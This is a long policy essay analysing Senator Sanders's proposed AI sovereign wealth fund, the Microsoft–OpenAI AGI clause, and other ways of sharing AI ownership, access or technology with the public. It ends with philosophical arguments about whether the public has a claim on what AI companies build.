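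Anthropic's founders control the company through one share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic would have to issue a second such share to the government, but two shares cannot both carry more than half of the vote. The most workable solution would be to split the 50.1% between the two shares.

With half of the votes, the government would be just short of a majority. If every shareholder voted, it could block a proposal but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. In practice many shareholders don't vote, so the government would usually win.

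#### The tax on later shares

A company would owe the government more shares whenever it issued stock, although Sanders calls the tax one-time. If it sold 20 shares to investors, it would give the government another 20 for free. This would keep the public's half from shrinking, but it would make raising money much more expensive.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 after paying the initial tax, so the government and the private owners each hold $500 of its stock. It then raises $100 by selling stock at a fair price.

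| Owner | Before the sale | After the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government | $500 | $550 |
| Existing private owners | $500 | $450 |
| New investors | None | $100 |
| Whole company | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The government gains $50 without paying anything, and the existing private owners lose $50. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's $122 billion funding round would have moved $61 billion from its private owners to the public. If a company sells stock to pay for a project, the project has to be worth more than twice its cost for the existing private owners to gain anything.

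Loans don't trigger the tax, so companies would borrow more. That is risky for a developer without profits, because it has to repay lenders even if its models fail. The problem would be solved if later share sales diluted the government's stake like everyone else's, but the public's percentage would then shrink with each sale. Alternatively, the fund could pay for its new shares.

The rule also covers stock paid to employees, including stock awarded before the bill passed. If the company in the example pays its staff $100 in cash, the government and the private owners each bear $50 of the cost, but if it pays them $100 in stock, the private owners bear all of it. The rule would burden start-ups most, because they are short of cash and often pay in stock instead.

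#### Penalties

A company that handed over too few shares would face a penalty based on a 60% rate. To reach 60%, it would have to issue 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones, which would give the government a clear majority. The penalty may be even larger as drafted, because the bill adds the extra shares to those the company already owes. The penalty for failing to file a return would be $1 million, which is trivial for a large developer.

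To help the Treasury find companies that owe the tax, businesses would have to report large purchases of AI products and services. In its summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders's office puts the threshold at $25 million.

### Splitting companies up and stopping them from leaving

The bill would require companies to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, so that the fund would receive shares only in the AI part. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the split.

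Ninety days is very little time to divide a business in two. OpenAI took ten months to complete its recapitalization after publishing its first plan, and it did not have to make such a division. It is also unclear where the AI business ends in a company like Google, whose search engine uses its AI models. The bill is inconsistent about when to tax companies that miss the deadline. One clause imposes no tax until the separation is complete, but the next imposes it at the deadline if that comes first.

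The separation rules may also reach much further than Sanders intended. No AI company could be "held" by an entity in another line of business, but the bill doesn't define "held". If it means owning any shares, Amazon and Google would have to give up their stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft its stake in OpenAI. If it means control, all three could keep their stakes.

The bill would also bar an AI company from sharing a director with any organization outside the industry. When OpenAI's recapitalization closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Those directors would have to give up one of their two seats, unless the Foundation counted as an AI company. The charity might then supervise the company more independently, although nothing suggests that Sanders intended this.

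Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad and weaken American ones against foreign competitors. Sanders anticipated part of this. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US tax law would still treat it as American in either of two cases:

- the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of the new owner
- its managers ran the group mainly from the United States, and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there

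Even then, a company with substantial business in its new country could escape. The rule would stop OpenAI from escaping by moving only its legal address, but it might not if the company also moved much of its work. Nor would it stop researchers from leaving to start a new company in London or Singapore, which is probably the greater danger over time. That could happen without moving an existing company, if investors expected the tax to apply to their next one.

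### Who would use the government's votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven commissioners with the Senate's approval, choosing four, including the chair, from a list supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from a list supplied by the Speaker of the House. Five of the seats would go to people who represent or know about labor, investment funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security.

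No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. But if the same party controlled both houses, its leaders would write all of the lists, including the names from outside their party. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own AI stock, and they could not work for an AI company in the two years before their term or the five years after it.

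#### Five goals, and profit is not one of them

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would elect as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed, and those directors would have to advance the same goals. Nobody could sue them for doing so, even when the goals conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other owners. The same protection would cover a whole board that acted on these goals.

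Under the Sanders bill, the government's directors could vote to delay a profitable model because it might eliminate thousands of jobs, and shareholders who lost money could not sue them. OpenAI's directors already put the mission ahead of stockholders on safety and security. The bill would give the government's directors similar freedom on a much wider range of issues, including the environment and jobs.

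The bill doesn't rank the goals, so the commission would have to decide what to do when they conflict. For example, a new data center might create jobs but increase pollution. A safety test might protect the public but help a competitor that skips it.

Reason argues that the fund would destroy its own value, because a business that acts against its own financial interests will not stay profitable. This is overstated, since solvency is one of the five goals and companies often survive expensive regulation. But a company can remain solvent while earning much less than it could. Every $1 trillion fall in the companies' combined value would cut the planned yearly payment by about $71 per person. The commission would therefore have to weigh safer AI or more jobs against smaller payments, although its goals do not require it to protect the payments.

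#### Owning half of every competitor

American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that the government would have directors on the boards of competing companies. US antitrust law generally forbids one person from being a director of two competitors. The bill would prohibit the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's directors have the same goals.

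The bill's ban on coordinating competitors could also keep the public from slowing AI down, which Sanders said it must be able to do in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If the commission voted to postpone the next models at both OpenAI and Anthropic for six months, it would be coordinating competitors, and if it did so at only one, that company would lose customers to the other. Congress would still need an ordinary safety law to slow the whole industry.

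The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so the public could check some of its work. It would also have to report each year on what commissioners did as company directors. But another clause bars commissioners from being company directors, so this report would be empty. The drafters probably meant the people the commission appoints to the boards.

### Whether everyone would get $1,000

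The yearly payment of $1,000 follows from the $7 trillion that Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or $1,000 each for 350 million people.

The $7 trillion is harder to check, because neither the press release nor the summary explains it. For half of the companies' shares to be worth that much, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion together. The table shows what different groups of companies would pay at the valuations given earlier, assuming that the tax did not change their total value.

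| Companies taxed | Total value | Fund's half | Yearly payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.35 trillion | $1.18 trillion | $168 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta | $7.7 trillion | $3.85 trillion | $550 |
| Sanders's estimate | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $1,000 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta | $16 trillion | $8 trillion | $1,143 |

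The estimate is plausible only if it includes most of the value of the largest technology companies. But the bill would first split off their non-AI businesses, such as online advertising, and the fund would own none of those. Investors might also pay less for AI companies once the government could overrule their financial interests. The payment could therefore easily be a few hundred dollars.

Sanders's office adds that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose money it had spent on them. But the fund would own half of the companies, so it would bear half of any fall in their value, and the payments would shrink too.

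#### Where the cash would come from

The fund would hold shares, so it would need to turn some of its value into cash to make payments. Under the bill, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, after the fund's running costs. The bill doesn't require the AI companies to pay any dividend, although Fortune (2026) described the payments as coming from a 5% dividend that the companies would pay.

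For the public's half of the shares to bring in $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the other half. A company that is still losing money, such as OpenAI, would have to raise all the money for its dividends elsewhere.

The fund could instead sell shares, which the bill neither requires nor forbids. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the stake is so large that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That is true only for a while, because if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, it would own about 30% of the companies after ten years. It would probably remain the largest shareholder, but it could no longer block a proposal alone. It would also have to find buyers for $350 billion of stock a year, nearly three times what Anthropic and its selling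 shareholders raised in November.

In their original article, the professors opposed selling the shares because the public would lose its votes. They suggested borrowing against the shares instead, an option the bill does not mention. The fund could then raise cash without giving up control, but it would have to pay interest, and if share prices fell, it might have to sell shares while prices were low.

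Even if there were enough cash, nobody would have a right to a check. The bill only authorizes Congress to spend the money. Congress would have to pass another law to release it, and could choose health care, education or housing over direct payments. The summary from Sanders's office makes the yearly payout sound automatic.

#### The ban on bailouts

The bill would bar the fund from using its money to rescue a failing AI company. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would still have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. The ban covers only the fund, so Congress could still lend a company money from the ordinary budget, or the Defense Department could give it a generous contract.

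### Prospects

The bill is very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't, it will lapse, but Sanders can introduce it again. When he published the text, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A tax can pass with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, but the Senate's rules would probably exclude the parts of the bill that have little effect on the budget, such as the forced separation and the directors' goals.

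President Trump could also veto the bill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that he liked the idea of public ownership and suggested that he and Sanders were not far apart economically, but Trump has pursued voluntary deals. They think such deals would probably give the public non-voting shares, on terms that a later administration could cancel. A law would treat every company alike, and the companies would know the terms in advance. But a congressional report in August warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

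Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI would have seemed radical until recently. Altman met Sanders after the announcement and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not with public ownership of half of the shares.

A lower rate would be closer to what the professors first proposed and would reduce several of the bill's problems. At 20%, a company with 100 shares would issue 25 more instead of 100. If it sold stock to pay for a project, the project would have to be worth more than 1.25 times its cost, instead of twice, for the existing private owners to gain. The government could not outvote everyone else. Based on Sanders's valuation of the companies, the yearly payment would be $400.

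## Sharing the technology instead of the shares

A company can give others the right to use its AI without giving them shares, dividends or a vote. The Sanders bill, by contrast, would give the public half of OpenAI but would not entitle anyone outside the company to run OpenAI's models.

Shareholders can still lose a lot of money this way. Suppose a company's model does a billion tasks a year. The company charges $10 for each task and spends $2 on it, so it makes a profit of $8 billion, and a public fund with half of the shares would have a claim on $4 billion. Suppose instead that the company has to license the model to competitors, and competition cuts the price to $4. If customers buy the same number of tasks, they save $6 billion, and the sellers' combined profit falls to $2 billion. Customers gain more from the license than the fund would have received from its shares, but they gain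 in proportion to how much AI they use, so someone who lost a job to the model and rarely used it would get almost nothing.

### What each kind of right gives the recipient

| Form of sharing | What the recipient can do | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License | Use the technology for the purposes and period in the contract | The company, when the contract expires or the recipient breaks it |
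| Copy of the weights | Run and alter the model on its own computers | Nobody, in practice |
| Access through the company's computers | Send requests to the model and receive answers | The company, unless a contract prevents it |
| Guaranteed computing | Run a set amount of work in a data center | Whoever operates the data center |
| Duty to hand over | Receive any of the above after a stated event | Whoever decides whether the event has happened |

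These rights are more useful together. A license is only legal permission, so a licensee without a copy of the weights still needs the company's cooperation. A charity with a copy also needs computers to run the model. With 1% of a large data center's time, it could do so without asking the developer. A government might also compel a license or seize a trade secret, which raises constitutional questions.

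### The clause that kept AGI from Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made rights to the technology depend on AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license Microsoft "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which excluded AGI. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that the parties needed something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

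According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about letting OpenAI's board cut them off by deciding that AGI had arrived, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

In 2023 the test for AGI became financial. Under an undisclosed agreement, which Willison describes from press reports, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The board could therefore no longer cut Microsoft off before those investors could expect their full return. A system that could do every job in the economy might not have counted as AGI if competitors kept prices low.

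It is unclear how much the clause threatened Microsoft by then. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who said Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But Microsoft evidently thought the clause was worth removing, because The Decoder reported that in June 2025 it was withholding its approval of OpenAI's recapitalization for that reason.

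#### The October 2025 terms

Microsoft got much of what it wanted when the recapitalization closed. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's access through 2032 would cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end three things:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including its cloud service's exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models for use in other software
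- the share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030

OpenAI therefore still had a good reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a good reason to hope that the panel would disagree.

The research rights also covered models that OpenAI built only for research or its own internal use. Microsoft's rights to model weights, model architecture and the code for running models were separate and did not end with AGI. OpenAI would therefore have had to share an AGI that it sold, but perhaps not one that it used only internally, for example to do research or trade on financial markets.

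Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the agreement capped the computing power it could use for this work, but the cap was well above what developers then used for their leading models.

#### The end of the clause in 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced a revised deal under which its license to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

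The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take those words to mean that the clause has ended. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reached the same conclusion. They are probably right about the payments and the license. The announcement also does not mention the research rights, so the expert panel might still have a role there.

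The clause kept AGI from one investor, Microsoft, without giving anyone else a right to it. The charity was supposed to look after AGI on humanity's behalf, but the exclusion was a term in a commercial contract that OpenAI and Microsoft could trade away. The 2026 change does have one advantage for everyone else, which is that OpenAI can now license its models to other companies and sell its products through any cloud provider, so Microsoft can no longer keep the technology from its competitors.

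### What the OpenAI Foundation can use

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit was to own AGI once OpenAI developed it, according to a follow-up letter by Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have let the nonprofit license the core technology but not own it, according to a summary of *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. After the recapitalization closed, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, mainly because of the nonprofit's powers over safety decisions and the company's directors. It still found the outcome contrary to the charitable mission.

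The Foundation now has a right to reasonable free access to the company's research, models and staff, and the company cannot end this right without the Foundation's written consent. But the agreement with the California Attorney General requires any access to advanced research and intellectual property to preserve the value of that property. Delaware's summary of the right, in Delaware News (2025), does not mention this condition.

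The condition matters because a secret loses much of its value when its owner shares it. The Foundation could probably use OpenAI's best model to search for new drugs and borrow engineers to help. Publishing the weights or giving a copy to a university would be much harder to justify. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what the Foundation reasonably needs, but it is unclear whether that lets the board override the condition.

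Microsoft's rights are in some ways clearer than the Foundation's. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft explicitly kept its rights to model weights, and it can build and sell products that use the technology. California's agreement does not mention weights. The Foundation's advantages are that its access has no end date and that it chooses the company's directors. If it wanted OpenAI to share an AGI widely, it would do better to appoint directors who agreed than to rely on its right of access.

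### The promise to stop competing and assist

In its Charter, OpenAI promises a more drastic form of sharing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and assist it. OpenAI describes the typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

If Anthropic met these conditions, OpenAI would have to stop building rival models, or at least stop racing to release them, and its engineers would work on Anthropic's models instead. OpenAI might also lend Anthropic its data centers, or hand over its research and weights. The Charter doesn't specify which kinds of help OpenAI would have to give, or require the competitor to pay for them.

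OpenAI would have plenty of room to decide that the promise did not apply. It could judge that the other project had the wrong values, that its safety work was inadequate, or that OpenAI itself was closer to AGI, since the promise covers only a project that gets close first. Under a promise like this one, neither of two developers who were level would have to stop, although that is when racing would be most dangerous. The promise would be easiest to trigger if OpenAI had fallen far behind, and by then it would have less help to offer.

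OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise and the cap on investors' profits as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap and may be backing away from the promise. Its April 2026 principles leave the promise out, according to Euronews (2026), although the Charter on its website still contained it in June. California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. This makes the promise difficult to drop quietly, though the requirement to publish it is weaker than a requirement to keep it would be.

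### Publicly built models

A government could also build its own AI and leave the companies' technology alone. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders recommend this in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. They share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but think that a government with half of the shares would start to want what the companies want. They would raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centers use, and influence the technology through what they call an AI Public Option.

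Under this plan, federal or state institutions would develop, own and operate models under democratic control. Citizens would hold no shares, and the government would have no seats on the boards of private companies. Schneier and Sanders do not propose a voting rule, so elected officials and the agencies they oversee would presumably exercise control, as they do for a public university or a water utility.

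The public model would influence private ones through competition. For example, if it protected users' privacy and were priced at only what it cost to run, a private company would have to offer something at least as good to keep its customers.

Switzerland has already built a small version. Public servants and university researchers trained a language model called Apertus on appropriately licensed data, using public supercomputers that run on renewable energy. Schneier and Sanders argue that it is far better than the leading commercial models on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules, but concede that it does not seriously compete with those models on performance.

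That gap is a serious problem if the aim is to share AGI. A government that wanted an equally capable model would probably have to spend on the same scale as Anthropic, which has committed about $70.7 billion for a single year. A cheaper model could hold down prices for routine work that doesn't require the best model. But if a private company had AGI and the public model fell short of it, the public would have no independent access to the abilities that make AGI valuable.

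### An Intelsat for AGI

Several governments could share the cost. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out such a plan, modeled on Intelsat, the treaty organization through which countries jointly owned communications satellites. He considers the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

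A new international body would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. The companies would keep their own shareholders, but the body would own the resulting models. Member countries would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the body's approval. This limit is 100 times the threshold in the Sanders bill. A developer that did not win a contract could lose the right to compete for AGI.

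The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. The founders would pay for the project in proportion to their shares.

| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
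| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15% together | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Only if they are members |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions would include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the values it should follow. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the US would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

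The second condition, the founders' separate agreement, could become the only limit on the US. Companies could buy shares, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the US would have at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds it needed. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves the second condition out.

The plan also has physical safeguards in case the US tried to take over. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If technically feasible, the body would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. But computers generally have to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controlled a working data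 center might still be able to copy the weights.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the AI, permission to trade in AI products, and part of the profits. If the project made $1 trillion in a year and every country qualified, each would get about $260 million plus $6 per resident. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the realistic alternative may be a single country making all the decisions.

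The US would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips by joining, and the other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if it refused. MacAskill acknowledges that such threats seem very unlikely today. He thinks governments might behave differently if they believed AGI was close and that they could lose all their power to whoever built it first. The plan would give one organization a near monopoly on AGI, and he worries mainly about bad decisions, bureaucracy and the concentration of power.

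### Whether sharing the technology spreads the danger

Sharing the weights of a powerful model can also be dangerous, because anyone who has them can try to train away the safeguards and then use the model to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. If a company finds a dangerous flaw after publishing the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Sharing ownership does not carry this risk, since a public fund could own half of OpenAI without having access to the weights.

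The risk depends heavily on who receives a copy. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one well-protected holder, independently of the others. With ten such holders, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% a year. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone. Giving a copy to one carefully guarded charity is therefore much safer than publication, though it still adds a target.

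A company can avoid most of this risk by keeping the weights to itself and running the model for users on its own computers, as MacAskill proposes for countries outside his project. It can then refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who abuses the service. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for wider, risk-based checks on customers' identities. Such checks are much easier to enforce when every request passes through the provider.

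Restricted access is a convincing answer to people who think sharing AGI has to mean publishing it. It is less convincing as a way of sharing power, because whoever can cut off a terrorist can also cut off a critic or a rival country. MacAskill's plan relies on this power. The project would decide whether a country had broken the rules, and a country that had would lose all AI-related trade.

Sam Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. According to Euronews, he thinks the solution is to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". But if everyone uses an AGI through one company's computers, that company still controls it. A contract could limit this control by guaranteeing recipients a fixed amount of computing at a fixed price and letting an independent body decide when to cut someone off. The company would keep the weights, but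 it could no longer withdraw access at will.

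## Whether the public has a claim on what a company builds

Every proposal for public or charitable ownership would require an AI company's owners to give something up. They owe it if the public already has a moral claim on what the company builds; otherwise, they are making a gift or losing their property. Supporters of a public claim cite humanity's accumulated work, public research funding, the risks everyone bears, and the power that AGI would bring. These arguments support different remedies, and few of them lead naturally to giving the public shares in the company.

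### Humanity's accumulated work

The most popular argument starts from training data:

1. Companies train AI models on text, images and code that millions of people made.
2. Without that work, the models would be worth little.
3. People whose work makes something valuable are entitled to part of its value.
4. The public is therefore entitled to part of the value of AI.

Senator Sanders relies on this argument in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, where he calls humanity's knowledge "a public resource far more valuable than oil".

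There is good evidence that the models depend on other people's work. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even at that speed and wage, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the models. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) infers that the text accounts for most of the models' value and that the companies' own work is incidental in comparison.

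The high cost of replacing the training text doesn't show that a company owes the public most of its revenue. Inventing English from scratch would also cost a fortune, but a publisher does not owe most of its revenue to English speakers. Much of the text is also free to any developer, so it cannot explain why one developer is worth $1.5 trillion and another nothing. Replacement cost is also a poor basis for setting the percentage a company should pay, because estimates of it vary so widely. At the wages Kandpal and Raffel assume, many recent datasets would cost more than $10 billion to write, and $10 billion is less than 1% of Anthropic's value at its listing. At what the Encyclopaedia Britannica actually cost per word, the same text would cost almost $4 trillion, more than twice Anthropic's value.

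#### Labor and what it earns

Philosophers have long asked whether contributing to something's value earns a share of it. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that the earth first belonged to everyone in common. On his account, someone who picks acorns comes to own them by mixing labor with them, and doesn't need everyone else's consent, provided there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". A company that trains a model on text meets this condition more easily than a farmer who fences a field, because everyone else can still read the text.

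Unlike the acorns in Locke's example, which grow without human labor, the books in a training dataset had to be written. Locke thought that labor produced at least nine-tenths of the value of useful goods, and authors did much of the labor behind a training dataset. His theory therefore supports a claim by authors better than a claim by the public.

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubted that mixing labor with something explains ownership. He asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the sea's owner or just waste his juice. The example raises a problem for a company that claims everything a model can do because it added its own work to humanity's, and raises the same problem for a blogger whose posts are a tiny fraction of the trillions of words involved. In *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea*, Mancilla uses the example to question breeders'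 ownership of genetically modified organisms, a close parallel because breeders also alter something they did not create.

Nozick still thought people could own things, as long as their ownership did not make others worse off by ending their free use of what had been unowned. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals can refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because anyone else can still get the chemicals. The owner of the only water hole in a desert cannot charge whatever he likes. An AI company resembles the researcher as long as rivals can build their own models. It would come closer to the water-hole owner if it bought up the chips they needed. Nozick's condition does not cover losing customers to a competitor, so the company would owe nothing to a translator whom its AI replaced.

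Nozick's test permits some terrible outcomes. The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, although the forceps could have saved many mothers and babies. The family took nothing from anyone, so its secrecy passes the test. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh use this example in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) to argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this claim from a right to decide how the technology is governed, and their argument does not require the public to own shares.

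#### Inherited knowledge

Besides training data, AI companies inherit the mathematics and computer science that earlier generations worked out. *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly's 2008 book *Unjust Deserts*, argues that inherited knowledge is the main source of all modern wealth. Alperovitz and Daly cite the economist Robert Solow, who attributed nearly 90% of US productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change in a broad sense. They conclude that the benefits of this inheritance should be spread much more widely, since nobody alive earned it.

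Solow's figure, however, covers all the growth that extra labor and capital could not explain, including growth from what people invented during those 40 years, so it does not measure inheritance. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, objects that the theory greatly undervalues individual thought. Watson (2009), in a review of *Unjust Deserts*, argues that if past society created today's wealth, the claim belongs to past society and not to us. One could reply that we are its heirs, but the AI companies' founders are its heirs too, and everyone can use inherited knowledge at once.

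The strongest objection is that the argument applies to every business. A bakery depends on inherited knowledge of yeast and ovens, and every inventor learns from earlier ones, yet few people think bakers or inventors owe the public half of their firms. If most income comes from a common inheritance, the obvious remedy is a general tax on large incomes or estates. Alperovitz and Daly do propose taxing estates, along with spreading shares more widely and subsidizing education.

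Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer part of this objection. Nozick held that people who passively receive a benefit do not have to pay for it, but AI developers gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This fairly distinguishes an AI company from a bakery and shows that the company owes something back, but not how much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people who contribute more may deserve more, and reject only a right to keep all of the benefit.

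In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the 1790s, Thomas Paine argued that farmers owned the improvements they made to land but owed everyone else a ground-rent for the land itself. He wanted to give each person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. The money would come from a tenth of each estate when its owner died, and more if the owner left no direct heirs. He included money and goods as well as land, because he thought nobody could grow rich without the help of society.

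A tenth share of the companies that Sanders wants to tax would pay each American about $200 a year, compared with $1,000 from the half he proposes. Paine also applied his principle to everyone's property, not just one industry's, and proposed collecting at the owner's death.

### The authors' rival claim

Sanders writes that some of the wealthiest people in the world have "essentially" stolen the creative work of millions. If so, they should compensate the people they stole from. Under his plan, a novelist whose ten books went into a training dataset would receive the same payment as someone who has never published anything.

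US courts have given authors some support. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a federal court in California held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. But courts have been stricter about how companies obtained their copies. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of its value at listing, to settle one case over books. Williams calls such payments a pittance and argues that what is legal may still be unjust. He compares AI training to the enclosure of English common land, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had a right to use.

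Paying every author would be difficult because, as Kandpal and Raffel note, most web pages do not identify their author in machine-readable form, let alone include payment details. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that a startup called Musical AI is working on ways to calculate how much each work contributes to a model's output. Until such methods work at scale, an equal payment to everyone might be a rough substitute for paying the millions of contributors who cannot be identified, though it would be a poor one for paying authors whom the companies can identify.

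The public might be owed access to AGI rather than ownership of it. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares AI trained on public knowledge to a public library. Libraries make books available to people who cannot afford them, without giving readers shares in publishing companies.

### Public money for research

AI companies use the results of publicly funded research and hire people whose education taxpayers helped pay for. According to the argument from public funding, taxpayers therefore deserve part of the companies' profits, because people who pay for an investment deserve part of the return.

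However, governments did not fund this research on an investor's terms. An investor gets shares because a contract grants them. Governments usually pay for research so that anyone can use the results, and a company that uses them is doing what the government intended. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that developers already give something back through taxes, salaries and purchases, but doubt that everyone who contributed is fairly repaid.

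In future, a government could ask for shares, royalties or a license in return for a new grant or time on a public supercomputer, and a company that disliked the terms could decline. For past research, ordinary taxes are a better way to repay the public than shares, because the same discoveries also helped drug companies, banks and many others.

### Risk without consent

AGI could harm people who never agreed to its development. If those who impose a serious risk on others owe them something, an AGI developer owes something to everyone.

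Many experts accept that the risk is serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so many of the outcomes they had in mind may fall far short of human extinction. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and government bodies most responsible for reducing the risks.

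Shares are a strange remedy for this problem. People who live beside a chemical plant can reasonably demand safety rules, and damages if it leaks, but owning half of the plant would not make a leak less likely. In the worst case, an accident would make the shares worthless just when their owners needed compensation, and any owners it killed could not be compensated.

Liability can discourage a company from taking the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes that developers put down a deposit before they deploy an AGI and lose the deposit if they deploy without independent safety certification, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company could earn $50 billion by releasing a model without certification. A public fund that owned half of the shares would have a claim on $25 billion of that, which would give the fund a reason to allow the release. If the company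 had to forfeit a $60 billion deposit, it would lose $10 billion overall by releasing the model.

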